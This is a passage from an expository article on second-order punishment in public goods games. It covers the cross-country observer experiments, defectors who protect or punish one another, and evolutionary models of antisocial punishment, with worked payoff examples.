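With a *k* of 0.5, the observer buys one point fewer than the average. This fits another result, that observers punished less than the players expected. It also shows why conformity alone may not sustain punishment. If everyone aims slightly below the average, the average falls each time the group meets, unless leniency is penalized.

The model can explain why Ann fines Ben if she believes that observers generally fine leniency, but it assumes this norm and doesn't explain where it comes from.

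Ann might also resent that Ben kept his money. Suppose she spends 4 points on punishing Dan while Ben spends nothing, which leaves her with 56 and him with 60. If she then buys two points against Ben, they both end with 54. She could do this just to make their earnings equal, without caring whether anyone punishes defectors. Kamei and colleagues acknowledge that a dislike of inequality can lead to such fines when observers have punished unequally.

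This explanation works less well for fines on observers who punished cooperators. Such an observer has already paid a fee, so someone who paid less usually widens the gap by fining them. Observers in Newcastle still fined them in nearly half of cases, which suggests that many cared whether the punishment was justified. Observers in Sonipat fined them much less often, and not significantly more often than they fined observers who treated cooperators differently, so the fines for leniency there are harder to distinguish from resentment over the fee.

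### Why the two universities differed

In Sonipat, only 37 percent of lone observers punished a defector who had exploited a cooperator, and they bought 1.12 points on average, compared with 4.09 in Newcastle. If anything, observers in Sonipat punished more when there were three of them, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. The 2023 draft of *Collective Sanction Enforcement* described the increase as significant and treated it as one of the main contrasts between the countries, so accounts based on the draft give the increase more weight than the later version does.

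Allowing observers to fine one another did not help in Sonipat. Without that option, three observers made defection and cooperation about equally profitable. With it, defection earned 7.6 points more than cooperation.

Kamei and colleagues suggest that unjustified punishment was part of the problem in Sonipat, because observers there seldom fined it. But Newcastle observers' readiness to fine unjustified punishers did not noticeably protect cooperators. When three observers could fine one another, each member of a cooperating pair lost about the same in both places, 7.6 points in Newcastle and 8.1 in Sonipat. Defectors' losses from exploiting a cooperator differed more, at 30 points in Newcastle and 16.5 in Sonipat.

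The researchers chose the two countries because they differ in how tight kinship ties were historically. The economist Benjamin Enke has argued that people from societies with looser kinship are more willing to punish on behalf of strangers. In a questionnaire after the experiment, the Newcastle participants did report being more willing than those in the other country to punish unfairness toward others, relative to unfairness toward themselves, but the difference was small (0.16 standard deviations).

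A comparison of two universities cannot establish that kinship is the cause, because the universities differ in many other ways and neither represents its country. Ashoka's fees are 55 times the University of Delhi's, so its students tend to come from wealthy families. The researchers controlled for family income within the samples, but that doesn't make the students typical of India. They also acknowledge that they lack positive evidence for the explanation based on norms.

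### Experiments that found little of it

Kiyonari and Barclay ran three experiments in which people played a cooperative game and could punish and reward one another. Participants rewarded those who had rewarded cooperators and punished those who had given no rewards. But they neither rewarded people who had punished defectors nor punished people who had not, and they did not even think better of the punishers. This remained true when the non-punishers were plainly unwilling to use any sanction to support cooperation. In the talk *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, Kiyonari described voluntary second-order punishment as "very rare" and second-order reward as common.

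These results are hard to reconcile with the metanorm theory. The participants punished people who failed to reward cooperators, so a general reluctance to fine people for doing nothing cannot explain the results. They seem to have regarded rewarding cooperators as something a good group member does, and punishing defectors as optional.

Martin and colleagues (2019), in *When do we punish people who don’t?*, found a different result. They used games played for money and descriptions of everyday situations, in which either the victim of a wrong or an observer failed to punish the wrongdoer. Participants consistently punished observers who failed to act. Kamei and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Krügel and Maaser in which an uninvolved bystander also punished someone for not punishing. Denant-Boemont and colleagues had also seen people fine non-punishers in a public goods game.

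The difference may lie in whose job it was to punish. Kamei and colleagues' observers had little else to do, so an observer who bought no points could seem to be neglecting the role. Martin and colleagues give the example of a boss, whose work includes disciplining employees and who might be fired for failing to punish them. In Kiyonari and Barclay's game, the potential punishers were ordinary participants who could also support cooperation by rewarding it. Kamei and colleagues' observers could only fine leniency or let it pass, and having to make that choice in 30 successive cases may have suggested to them that leniency called for a response. None of these experiments varied the role and the available responses separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

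### Whether the fines are large enough to matter

Kamei and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of whether leniency cost an observer more than it saved. In Newcastle, an observer who could be fined by the others spent about 3.3 points on average on punishing an exploiter. Observers had to buy points in twos, so the smallest fine was 6. Stricter observers fined more lenient ones in 55 percent of cases, so a lenient observer lost at least 3.3 points on average to each stricter one. One stricter observer was therefore roughly enough to cancel the saving, and two would more than cancel it.

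Strict observers were sometimes fined too, though less often than lenient ones. This reduces the gain from being strict, so the estimate probably overstates the pressure to punish.

Second-order punishment also requires that a lenient observer be grouped with a stricter one. When observers could fine one another, 74 percent of those in Newcastle punished an exploiter, compared with 48 percent in Sonipat. If the observers in a group decided independently, one who did nothing would be grouped with two others who also did nothing about 7 percent of the time in Newcastle and 27 percent in Sonipat. Boyd and Richerson's argument has the same limitation, because it assumes that nearly everyone already punishes. Second-order punishment may strengthen an existing habit of punishing defectors, but the results from Sonipat give little reason to think that it can create one.

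Outside the laboratory, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied warfare among nomadic herders in East Africa, where, as Kamei and colleagues note, informal punishment took the place of formal institutions. Communities without courts or police can therefore punish on a significant scale. A metanorm could enforce such punishment, but the punishment could also persist for other reasons, such as the private gains Roberts describes.

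## Why a defector would protect another defector

An observer who doesn't punish a defector leaves him with more money, but often only wants to save the fee. Another defector has a stronger reason to want leniency. If Carla keeps her tokens too, she may want to stop Ann from punishing Dan because Ann may fine her next. But Carla also earns more whenever Dan contributes, so she could equally well gain from seeing him punished. Several evolutionary models cover this second possibility, in which defectors punish one another.

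### What counts as protection

A third player, Carla, protects Dan by lowering his expected punishment, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, or by repaying him for a fine. If Dan has a 50 percent chance of losing 12 tokens, his expected punishment is 6 tokens, and Carla protects him if she lowers it to 4.

The definition also needs a baseline, which is how players in the protector's position usually behave. If group members normally fine defectors and Ben does not fine Dan, Dan loses less than he could have expected. Ben's inaction does not protect Dan if nobody expected Ben to punish defectors.

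Because the definition concerns effects, a player can protect Dan without meaning to.

| Form of protection | Example | Cost to the protector | Does it need an intention to protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a sanction | Ben buys no points against Dan, though players usually would | None. Ben saves the fee | No. Ben may only want to keep his money |
| Concealing the defection | Carla tells Ann that Dan paid in, or keeps quiet about what she saw | Silence is free, but a lie may cost Carla her good name | A lie on Dan's behalf does, but silence may be indifference |
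| Striking at the punisher | Carla fines Ann for having fined Dan | The fee, and any revenge Ann takes | No. Carla may be angry with Ann for other reasons |
| Compensating the punished player | Carla gives Dan tokens after Ann's fine | Every token she gives | Usually, though a couple who share their income do it automatically |
| Voting against a sanctioning rule | Carla votes to abolish the punishment stage | Little or nothing | No. A cooperator may vote the same way to avoid the fees and fines |

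In Axelrod's game, a defector's expected fines are proportional to the chance of being seen, so a friend who cut that chance from 0.3 to 0.2 would cut the expected fines by a third. Concealment also weakens the metanorm, because an agent that never saw the defection cannot be punished for ignoring it. Concealment was impossible in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, where the screen showed every contribution.

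Carla must pay 12 tokens to undo a fine that cost Ann 4, whereas assigning Ann two punishment points would cost Carla 2 tokens and Ann 6. Compensation also does nothing directly to discourage Ann from fining Dan again. It works better if Carla and Dan agree to it in advance. Suppose they promise to split any fine equally. Ann must then fine Dan 24 tokens to make him lose the 12 he gains by defecting. That costs her 8 tokens instead of 4, which is as much as she would gain from one round of his contributions.

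A vote against punishment protects every defector at once, but only if it changes the result. It is also weak evidence of the voter's motives, because a cooperator might reasonably oppose a punishment stage too. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players who stayed in the same group earned slightly less on average over ten rounds when they could punish.

### When a strike pays for itself

Suppose Carla runs a risk *p* of losing *f* tokens to a fine in each round. By paying a fee *c* once to strike at Ann, she can permanently lower that risk to *q*. She then saves (*p* − *q*) × *f* on average in every later round. If *d* is the chance that each round leads to another, she can expect *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, or *d*/(1 − *d*), more rounds. The strike therefore pays if

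*c* < (*d*/(1 − *d*)) × (*p* − *q*) × *f*.

In a hypothetical example, the strike costs 2 tokens and the fine is 12. Each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, so Carla can expect nine more. If the strike lowers her risk of being fined by 5 percentage points, she saves an average of 0.6 tokens per round, or 5.4 in all, which is more than the strike cost her. She would still come out ahead if her risk fell by only 2 points. The result depends more on the length of the game, since even with the 5-point reduction, she would lose tokens on average if the chance of another round were below about 77 percent.

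Carla's profit depends heavily on the effect on Ann being permanent. If the effect halves with each round, Carla saves only about 1 token in total and loses money on the strike. To break even, she needs at least 81 percent of the effect to last from one round to the next. Ann may also strike back. If the chance that she fines Carla 6 tokens in return is more than about 57 percent, Carla's expected profit of 3.4 tokens is wiped out, even if the exchange stops there.

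The inequality includes only Carla's own money, so it applies to a defector who does not care about Dan. A defector who does care needs a smaller private return. Suppose the strike also lowers Dan's risk by 25 points, which saves him 27 tokens over nine rounds. If Carla values one of Dan's tokens at a tenth of one of her own, his saving is worth 2.7 tokens to her, which is enough to cover the fee. Friends and relatives may therefore protect a defector when an unrelated defector would not, although allies who take sides can turn a single fine into a feud.

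### Free riding among protectors

Suppose a larger group contains three defectors, and Carla lowers the risk for each of them by 5 points by punishing Ann. Each defector saves 5.4 tokens, for a total of 16.2, but Carla keeps only 3.4 after paying the fee. The other two free-ride on her protection, just as Ben and the others earlier free-rode on the punishment Ann carried out.

If a second strike would add nothing, the defectors face a volunteer's dilemma of their own. When they decide at the same time without consulting one another, each is indifferent between striking and waiting if there is a 37 percent chance (2 divided by 5.4) that none of the others will strike. With three defectors, this happens when each strikes with 39 percent probability, and in 23 percent of cases nobody does. With ten, each strikes with only 10 percent probability and nobody does in 33 percent of cases, so a strike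 is less likely even though more defectors would gain from it.

A higher fee makes the problem worse. At a fee of 6, no defector would punish a punisher alone, because doing so would save that defector only 5.4, even though it would save the three defectors 16.2 in total. They would need to agree to share the fee, or have a rule that players fine anyone who does not punish a punisher. Boyd and Richerson's argument does not explain how a handful of defectors would establish such a rule.

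Ann has already fined Dan, so he is probably the most likely to be fined again and has the most to gain from stopping her. The other defectors can wait for him to do it. Selfish players are therefore more likely to defend themselves against a punisher than to protect another defector.

### Groups that enforce or resist an outside rule

In the public goods game, the players themselves decide whether to punish. Between 1988 and 1990, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed models in which an outside authority punishes a whole group when one member breaks a rule, as when a sergeant cancels a platoon's leave because of one dirty rifle. Each member then has a stake in what the others do. Members may enforce the rule on one another, revolt against it or remain passive, and the best response depends on factors such as the group's size and cohesion. Enforcement is stable only if members have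 enough reason to prefer it to both revolt and passivity.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these responses can arise. Four soldiers each lose an amount *v* for every soldier who breaks the rule. A soldier who obeys it loses 8. A soldier can give up 0.5 to put pressure on a comrade, who then always obeys. If each soldier pressures a different comrade, all four obey and each loses 8.5 in total.

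| Loss to each soldier per violation (*v*) | Payoff to each if all break the rule | Payoff to each if all press and obey | What suits the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20 | −8.5 | Enforcing the rule |
| 1.5 | −6 | −8.5 | Resisting pressure to obey |
| 0.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 | Doing nothing, since nobody has a reason to press |

A soldier left alone breaks the rule in all three cases, because obeying means losing 8 to prevent a loss of at most 5. A soldier gains by pressing a comrade whenever *v* is greater than 0.5. Enforcement benefits the group as a whole only if 4 × *v* is greater than 8.5, which means *v* must be above about 2.1.

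When *v* is between 0.5 and 2.1, each soldier gains by pressing someone else, but all four lose if everyone does it. At 1.5, each would be 2.5 better off if they all agreed to leave one another alone. But any one of them could gain 1 by breaking the agreement, since they would lose 0.5 by pressing a comrade and save 1.5. The soldiers may therefore need to punish anyone who presses a comrade. This would protect rule-breakers, and for once the protection would make the whole group better off, though not the sergeant.

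*The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (Heckathorn 1996) calls this kind of game an altruist's dilemma. The players together give up more by contributing than the resulting collective good is worth to them, so everyone does better if all defect than if all cooperate. Selfish players defect anyway, but altruistic players cooperate because each knows that the other would like them to, and both end up worse off. Heckathorn's example is his own family. Its senior members thought the adults were spending too much on presents for one another, so they had each adult draw one name from a hat and buy only for that person.

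Groups may also resist a rule that serves a wider public. A research grant listed by Grantome proposed experiments to test a theory of how peers influence obedience to the law. Its examples of peers working against an authority were students who support one another's drinking and workers whose norms limit how much anyone produces. The theory covers the strength of official sanctions, the cost of obeying, the chance of detection, and the cost and effectiveness of persuading others to obey or disobey. These correspond closely to the quantities in the soldiers' example, but the grant abstract gives no results.

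Rewards can produce resistance as well. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* describes simulations in which individual incentives to work for the collective good led agents to enforce norms against doing so. Competition is one possible cause. If an employer pays a bonus only to the most productive worker, then when one worker works harder, the others are less likely to get it, so they have a reason to defend those who work less. Second-order free riding may then unintentionally help the collective good rather than harm it, because workers who leave enforcement of the norm to others weaken it.

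Even so, Heckathorn's work gives as much reason to expect defectors to enforce the rule against one another. In the first row of the table, a soldier gives up 8 to obey and saves 5, but gives up only 0.5 to make someone else obey and also saves 5. He will press his comrades to obey while breaking the rule himself if he can. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that cooperation in getting others to comply was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in complying oneself. He concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action to start and to survive hard times. Hypocrites who all press one another can end up obeying a rule that none of them would have obeyed unprompted.

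### Defectors who punish defectors

The same hypocrisy can benefit a player in the public goods game. Suppose Ann and Ben contribute their 20 tokens while Carla and Dan keep theirs. The pot returns 16 to each player, so Carla ends the round with 36. If Dan contributed too, the pot would return 24 to each player and Carla would end with 44, so she does best as the only defector. If five punishment points are enough to make Dan contribute, Carla spends 5 tokens once and gains 8 in every round that he keeps contributing.

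Roberts notes that his condition for profitable punishment holds whether the punisher cooperates or defects, because both kinds of punisher gain when someone else starts to contribute. Earlier theorists had usually assumed that punishers cooperate. In his simulation, the tendencies to cooperate and to punish evolved separately, so an agent could have either without the other.

In the simulation in *Selfish Punishment*, Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson (2007) found that contributing and punishing became negatively correlated, so the agents that punished cheaters tended to be cheaters themselves. An agent that both contributes and punishes loses by doing each, while a cheater can use its gains from cheating to offset what it loses by punishing. According to Binghamton University, Eldakar and Wilson regard this as a division of labour, in which altruists let the punishers exploit them and the punishers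 keep other cheaters in check. They took the idea from a study in which the people most likely to cheat were also the most likely to punish other cheaters. Some worker bees seem to do something similar, laying a few eggs of their own while preventing other workers from laying any.

Defectors who do not punish easily upset the arrangement between selfish punishers and altruists who do not punish, since they exploit the altruists without giving up any of their own payoff to punish others. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) report Eldakar and Wilson's later finding that selfish punishers can survive alongside these altruists only if non-punishing defectors are scarce enough.

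How the population reproduces also matters. Nakamaru's *The coevolution of altruism and punishment* compared two versions of a model with four types of agent: cooperators and defectors, each with or without a tendency to punish defectors. An agent's payoff affected only its survival in one version and only its fertility in the other. When agents mixed freely, defectors who punished helped cooperators to evolve in the survival version but not in the fertility version. When agents occupied fixed places on a grid, defectors who punished helped cooperators who punished to spread in both versions, while cooperators who did not punish hindered that spread.

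Nakamaru interprets the punishment as spite, meaning that an agent harms itself to harm another more. Carla punishes Dan because she wants him to contribute, whereas a spiteful agent gains from its rival's loss even if the rival never changes its behaviour. Spite probably does better in the survival version because a rival that dies leaves a place for others to fill.

Helbing and colleagues also put the four types on a grid, but their agents were more likely to copy a neighbour the better that neighbour had done. Each agent belonged to five overlapping groups of five. Cooperators paid 1 into each group's pot, and punishers of both kinds then fined the defectors in their groups. When everyone could interact with everyone else, ordinary defectors won.

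On the grid, the outcome depended on the fee and the fine. Cooperators of each kind formed clusters, with defectors in between. Defectors overran the clusters that did not punish, and punishing cooperators then took over the territory. If the fine was large enough, punishing cooperators eventually eliminated the second-order free riders, although they had no advantage over them in direct competition. Punishing defectors usually died out early because they paid to fine others and were fined themselves.

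Defectors who punished other defectors survived only when the fee for punishing was very low. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) put the limit at 0.013 when the pot is multiplied by 3.5. An agent surrounded by four defectors pays this amount per group to fine all of them. For a 20-token contribution, that is about a quarter of a token, whereas Ann paid 4 tokens to fine Dan alone. In this narrow range, cooperators who punished and defectors who punished together drove out the defectors who did not. The punishing defectors benefited from the cooperators' contributions and helped them fine the other defectors, but this partnership broke down when the fee or the fine was higher.

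These simulations show that defectors can sometimes gain by punishing one another, but they did not test that strategy against protection. Agents in Roberts's, Nakamaru's and Helbing and colleagues' models can punish only defectors, so no agent could punish a cooperator for punishing. In *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, Wolff allowed players to retaliate, and retaliation evolved. Punishment could then raise cooperation when mutations occurred, but could not keep everyone cooperating. This result makes resistance to punishers more plausible, though players who retaliate are defending themselves and not necessarily anyone else.

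### What decides whether defectors protect or punish

The earlier inequality left out what Carla loses when Dan escapes punishment. If her strike at Ann makes him less likely to contribute, she receives less from the pot. Let *h* be this average loss per round. The strike now pays only if

*c* < (*d*/(1 − *d*)) × ((*p* − *q*) × *f* − *h*).

In the illustration, Carla saves 0.6 tokens per round because her own risk of a fine falls by 5 percentage points. Suppose the strike also lowers the chance that Dan contributes in a given round by 5 points. His contribution of 20 tokens is worth 8 to her, so she loses 0.4 per round. Her net gain is then 0.2 per round, or 1.8 over nine rounds, which no longer covers the fee of 2. If Dan responds more strongly to punishment, she does worse.

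The result changes if Dan's contributions are worth less to Carla. If the pot is multiplied by 1.2 instead of 1.6, each token returns 0.3 to her, and her loss falls to 0.3 per round. The strike then gains her 2.7 tokens, which makes it worthwhile. It is also worthwhile if Dan is so stubborn that he would keep his tokens whatever Ann did, since Carla then loses nothing by protecting him. When one member's effort harms the others, as with the bonus for the most productive worker, *h* is negative and protection becomes even more attractive.

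Whether Carla has reason to defend Dan also depends on how Ann chooses whom to punish. If Ann fines every defector, Carla can reduce her own risk by defending Dan, because this makes Ann more reluctant to punish anyone. If Ann has a particular grievance against Dan, or learns that Carla retaliates only when she is fined herself, Carla has no need to defend him. She would do best to retaliate only against her own fines, let Ann punish Dan, and collect her share of what he contributes.

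So selfish defectors should protect one another when punishers treat them alike and they gain little from one another's contributions. They should punish one another when fines are cheap and make the other defectors contribute. An experiment could test this by changing the multiplier while keeping the fee and fine the same, to see whether defectors switch between fining punishers and fining other defectors. Direct tests of defectors shielding one another are scarce, and existing data on whom defectors punish do not clearly favour either prediction. Raihani and Bshary cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Falk and colleagues in which cooperators mostly punished defectors, while defectors punished cooperators and other defectors about equally. Defectors should have spared other defectors if they were protecting one another, or cooperators if they wanted more contributions. A mixture of the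 two motives could produce the same totals, as could a desire to earn more than everyone else.

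## Evolutionary models in which defectors punish cooperators

In most of the evolutionary models described so far, agents could punish defectors but not cooperators. Around 2010, several modellers removed this restriction. Punishment then often no longer helped cooperation, and in some models it kept cooperators from spreading. In other models, cooperation could recover, depending on who could punish, who met whom and what players knew about one another.

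Defectors in these models usually punish every cooperator they meet, whether or not the cooperator has punished anyone. This is antisocial punishment, but not necessarily counter-punishment. It still protects other defectors indirectly, because it lowers the payoffs of cooperators who punish, which makes them rarer.

### When both sides can punish

In 2010, David Rand and colleagues added antisocial punishment to a prisoner's dilemma in which agents occupied fixed places on a grid. When payoffs affected survival, a few cooperators could no longer spread through a population of defectors. Nakamaru had found that punishment could help cooperators in a similar setting, but her agents could punish only defectors.

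Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, use payoffs simple enough to show what changes. Consider a large group in which a share *x* of the members contribute and punish defectors, while the rest defect. Contributing costs 0.1. A punisher's fees rise with the share of targets in the group, up to 0.1, and a target's fines rise with the share of punishers, up to 0.5. Everyone gets the same benefit from the contributions. If the defectors do not punish, the punishing cooperators earn more than they do when

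0.5*x* > 0.1 + 0.1(1 − *x*),

which means that *x* must be above one third. If the defectors all punish cooperators, the cooperators lose a further 0.5(1 − *x*) in fines and the defectors pay 0.1*x* in fees. The condition becomes

0.5*x* + 0.1*x* > 0.1 + 0.1(1 − *x*) + 0.5(1 − *x*),

and *x* must now be above 58 percent. Either side can hold its position once it is common enough, as Boyd and Richerson's argument would suggest. Antisocial punishment makes it harder for cooperators to reach that point.

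Competition between groups might still favour cooperation, as Henrich and Boyd supposed. Powers and colleagues tested this by forming groups at random from a common pool. The groups reproduced for several generations and then returned their members to the pool, so groups that had grown more supplied more of the next generation. Antisocial punishment still prevented cooperation from evolving under a range of group sizes and mixing rates. With these payoffs, cooperation can spread without any punishment in groups of fewer than nine, because a contributor gets back 0.9 divided by the group size, which exceeds the cost of 0.1.

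### Players who stay out of the game

Cooperators who punish need some way to become common in a population of defectors. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) gave them one by letting players stay out of the public goods game. Those who stay out, called loners, receive a fixed income that is higher than what participants earn when nobody contributes but lower than what participants earn when most contribute.

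Without punishment, cooperators, defectors and loners tend to replace one another in turn. Defectors exploit cooperators and spread until the pot holds little. Loners then earn more than defectors and replace them. Once most players are loners, a few cooperators who join the game together earn more than the loners. This cycle gives cooperators who punish defectors repeated chances to become common, which they do not get when everyone has to play.

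In Hauert and colleagues' model, loners and defectors could not punish cooperators. In Rand and Nowak's (2011) *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, a player could contribute, defect or stay out, and could punish or spare each of these three types, which gives 3 × 8 = 24 strategies. Punishment no longer increased cooperation, and antisocial punishment became common over a wide range of parameters. Most of the antisocial punishers were loners.

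A loner has reason to punish cooperators because they are the type most likely to replace loners. Suppose two of four players stay out for an income of 24 while the other two contribute 20 tokens each. The pot holds 64 after multiplication, so each contributor earns 32. If each loner buys two punishment points against each contributor, at the usual fee and fine, all four players end up with 20. When cooperators are rare, most loners never meet one and keep their 24, while cooperators meet punishing loners in nearly every group. Defectors can use punishment in the same way to keep loners from replacing them. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment mostly serves to protect players from potential competitors.

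García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, showed that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but loners cannot. Which version is more realistic depends on whether those who stay out can still harm those who take part. A fisherman who refuses to join a harbour cooperative can still cut its nets, but one who has moved to another coast cannot. Rand and Nowak also ran an experiment in which people chose whether to join an optional game and later stated how they would punish each level of contribution in a compulsory one. Those who had stayed out chose harsher punishment for the highest contribution. This suggests that some non-participants would punish contributors if they could, though it does not show that they usually can.

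Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen instead added reputation, in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite* (2012). When players could learn how others punished, selection favoured fining defectors and sparing cooperators, even if punishers were rare at first. In the four-player game, if Dan knows that Ann fines defectors, he may contribute from the start, and Ann gains 8 tokens from his contribution without paying a fee. If he knows that Carla fines cooperators, he has a reason to defect when he plays with her, so her reputation for antisocial punishment loses her those 8 tokens. The argument assumes that players adjust to what they know, so it fails when punishment is anonymous, as it was in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

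### How defectors can shield the cooperators who punish them

An antisocial punisher pays a fee that other defectors can avoid. Defectors therefore have their own second-order free riders, and Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found that these can rescue cooperation. Their model has four strategies:

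- plain cooperators, who contribute and never punish
- punishing cooperators, who contribute and fine all defectors
- plain defectors, who neither contribute nor punish
- antisocial punishers, who defect and fine all cooperators.

As in Helbing and colleagues' model, agents on a grid play in overlapping groups of five and tend to copy successful neighbours. Both kinds of punisher pay the same fee and impose the same fine, so neither has an advantage by design.

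When everyone could interact with everyone else, defectors won unless the pot's multiplier exceeded the group size of 5. On the grid, a multiplier of 3.8 was enough for clusters of plain cooperators to survive without punishment. Antisocial punishers did little harm there and survived only in a narrow range of fees and fines.

Cooperators needed punishment to survive at a multiplier of 3. In a population with only punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers, the cooperators died out at every fee and fine. Adding the other two strategies let punishing cooperators take over the whole grid at some of the same fees and fines. In the run that Szolnoki and Perc describe, the takeover happened in four steps.

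1. Both kinds of cooperator declined quickly from a random start. Plain cooperators disappeared, but a few punishing cooperators survived in a small cluster surrounded by plain defectors.
2. The cluster grew, because its members benefited from one another's contributions and fined the defectors at its edge.
3. The plain defectors around the cluster also bordered on antisocial punishers. Near the cluster, the antisocial punishers paid to fine cooperators and the plain defectors did not, so the plain defectors earned more and spread outwards.
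4. The cluster expanded behind them. Once the antisocial punishers had gone, the punishing cooperators replaced the last plain defectors too.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a group contains two punishing cooperators, two plain defectors and one antisocial punisher. With the fee and fine used in the run, punishing one player reduces the punisher's payoff by 0.09 and the target's by 0.2. Each player receives 1.2 from the pot.

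| Strategy | Contribution | Fines suffered | Fees paid | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing cooperator | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Plain defector | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Antisocial punisher | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The plain defector earns 0.18 more than the antisocial punisher, only because it pays no fees. If a plain defector replaces the antisocial punisher, each punishing cooperator loses 0.2 less in fines. The cooperators still earn less than the defectors in this mixed group, but cooperators inside the cluster also belong to groups in which everyone contributes and earns 2. Away from all cooperators, plain defectors and antisocial punishers earn the same.

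Szolnoki and Perc tested this explanation by placing two clusters of punishing cooperators in a grid of antisocial punishers. Only the smaller cluster had a layer of plain defectors around it. It grew until it filled the grid, while the much larger cluster shrank.

A higher fee also widens the gap between plain defectors and antisocial punishers, so the protective layer advances faster. With the fine held constant, raising the fee could therefore help punishing cooperators, although defectors won if the fee was too high. At lower fees, three strategies could coexist indefinitely, with antisocial punishers replacing punishing cooperators, punishing cooperators replacing plain defectors, and plain defectors replacing antisocial punishers near the remaining cooperators. In *Punish, but not too hard* (2010), where some defectors punished other defectors, cooperation did not increase steadily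 with the fine either.

In Szolnoki and Perc's model, plain defectors incidentally shield the cooperators that eventually eliminate them. This would probably also happen if antisocial punishers fined only cooperators who punish. Every cooperator in the surviving cluster is a punisher, so the antisocial punishers would pay the same fees there.

Population size is a more serious limitation. The run began with 640,000 agents, and punishing cooperators only just survived its first stage. In a small population, this strategy could easily die out before a protected cluster formed. Szolnoki and Perc attribute part of their disagreement with Rand and colleagues to population size, because the earlier results depended heavily on how common each strategy was at the start. They regard such results as an artefact of small grids, since a successful cluster needs to form only once in a large enough population.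 That is reasonable for determining which strategy wins in the long run on a very large grid, but the results from small grids seem more relevant to a village of several hundred people.

### Defectors who reward one another

Defectors could also reward one another. In a 2015 model by Miguel dos Santos, cooperators and defectors could each set up a reward fund and share it among their own members. Cooperation broke down, even when players could punish those who did not pay into the fund. It recovered only if defectors' funds were less effective, for example because groups that had produced more of the public good could give larger rewards.

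Szolnoki and Perc reached a result more favourable to cooperation the same year in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*. They placed the players on a grid, where rewards are worth most to players surrounded by others of their own kind. Suppose four players each gain 5 tokens from their shared reward fund. If all four contribute in the standard public goods game, they end with 37 each, but if all four defect, they end with 25 each. Because the rewards cancel out, the cooperators keep their advantage of 12. In a mixed population, defectors can collect their rewards and also share in what nearby cooperators contribute, so this advantage disappears.

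Szolnoki and Perc (2017) note that below a certain multiplier everyone defects, no matter how effective the rewards are. Punishment has no such limit in their model, but a lower multiplier requires higher fines.

### A public that penalises those who punish

In the models above, players who defect or stay out of the game punish cooperators. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, considers a population in which third parties spare wrongdoers and make life harder for anyone who confronts them. This is close to a third player protecting defectors. The model is set in politics, and its three strategies are those of defenders of democratic institutions, disruptors who break the institutions' norms, and a "non-punishing public". A citizen follows the third strategy by overlooking a leader's packing of a court but turning against people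 who protest it.

Anyone can switch strategy, and strategies that earn more than the average become more common. Topaz assumes that defenders beat disruptors when only those two strategies are present. Without disruptors, the public does better than defenders, because defending institutions takes time and effort. In one version of the model, disruptors also beat the public, so the three strategies cycle. Defenders drive back disruptors, the public replaces defenders, and disruptors return once few defenders remain.

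Whether this cycle persists depends on six rates, two for each strategy. When nearly everyone follows one strategy, one of the other two grows and the other shrinks. If the product of the three shrinking rates is greater than the product of the three growth rates, the swings become more extreme and each phase lasts longer than the last. For example, if every shrinking rate is 1 and every growth rate is 0.5, the time spent near each extreme eventually grows eightfold each cycle. If the product of the growth rates is greater, the population settles into a stable mixture.

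In the other version, the public and disruptors can each spread when rare among the other. Let *b* be the growth rate of a few defenders among disruptors, and *a* the rate at which a few defenders decline among the public. Let *c* be the growth rate of a few disruptors among the public. Defenders disappear if the public's own growth rate among disruptors is at least

*b* / (1 + *a*/*c*).

If all three rates are 1, this threshold is 0.5, so the public can drive out defenders even when its advantage over disruptors is only half as large as the defenders' own. At the threshold, the population ends up as two thirds disruptors and one third public. Below it, all three strategies survive.

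Both versions depend on defenders being at a disadvantage among the public even when there is nobody to confront. Topaz points out that a penalty imposed only when a defender confronts a disruptor would not produce this disadvantage. If Carla fined Ann only after Ann had fined Dan, Carla would protect Dan, but Ann would lose nothing in a group without defectors. The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its account of the public suggests, which is that protection can sustain defection when being ready to punish is itself a disadvantage, for instance because people dislike anyone with a reputation for confrontation.

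The evidence for the public's behaviour is also indirect. Topaz cites survey experiments in which an undemocratic position reduced a hypothetical candidate's vote share by about 12 percentage points overall, but only about 3.5 in scenarios resembling real elections. Other studies found that uncivil or violent confrontation can reduce public support. Nobody has directly tested whether the people who excuse norm-breaking also penalise those who oppose it.

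In a finite population, a strategy can disappear for good when its last follower switches. Topaz simulated the cyclical version with one set of payoffs and 1,000 agents. The public was the first strategy to disappear in 74 percent of runs, and defenders took over in 73 percent. When agents occasionally adopted a strategy at random, lost strategies could return. In populations of at least 1,000, disruptors then held a majority between 19 and 45 percent of the time, depending on population size and how often agents switched at random. This kind of protection may therefore require a steady supply of newcomers or people trying something different.

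People may also punish defectors on the other side but spare those on their own. In *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the population has two subsets that mix freely, and cooperators fine only defectors from the other subset. Cooperation can last if both subsets punish about equally, because defectors in each still face fines from cooperators in the other. If one subset punishes less, defectors in the other can take advantage of the weaker punishment, and cooperation weakens throughout the population.

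### Punishment from a common pool

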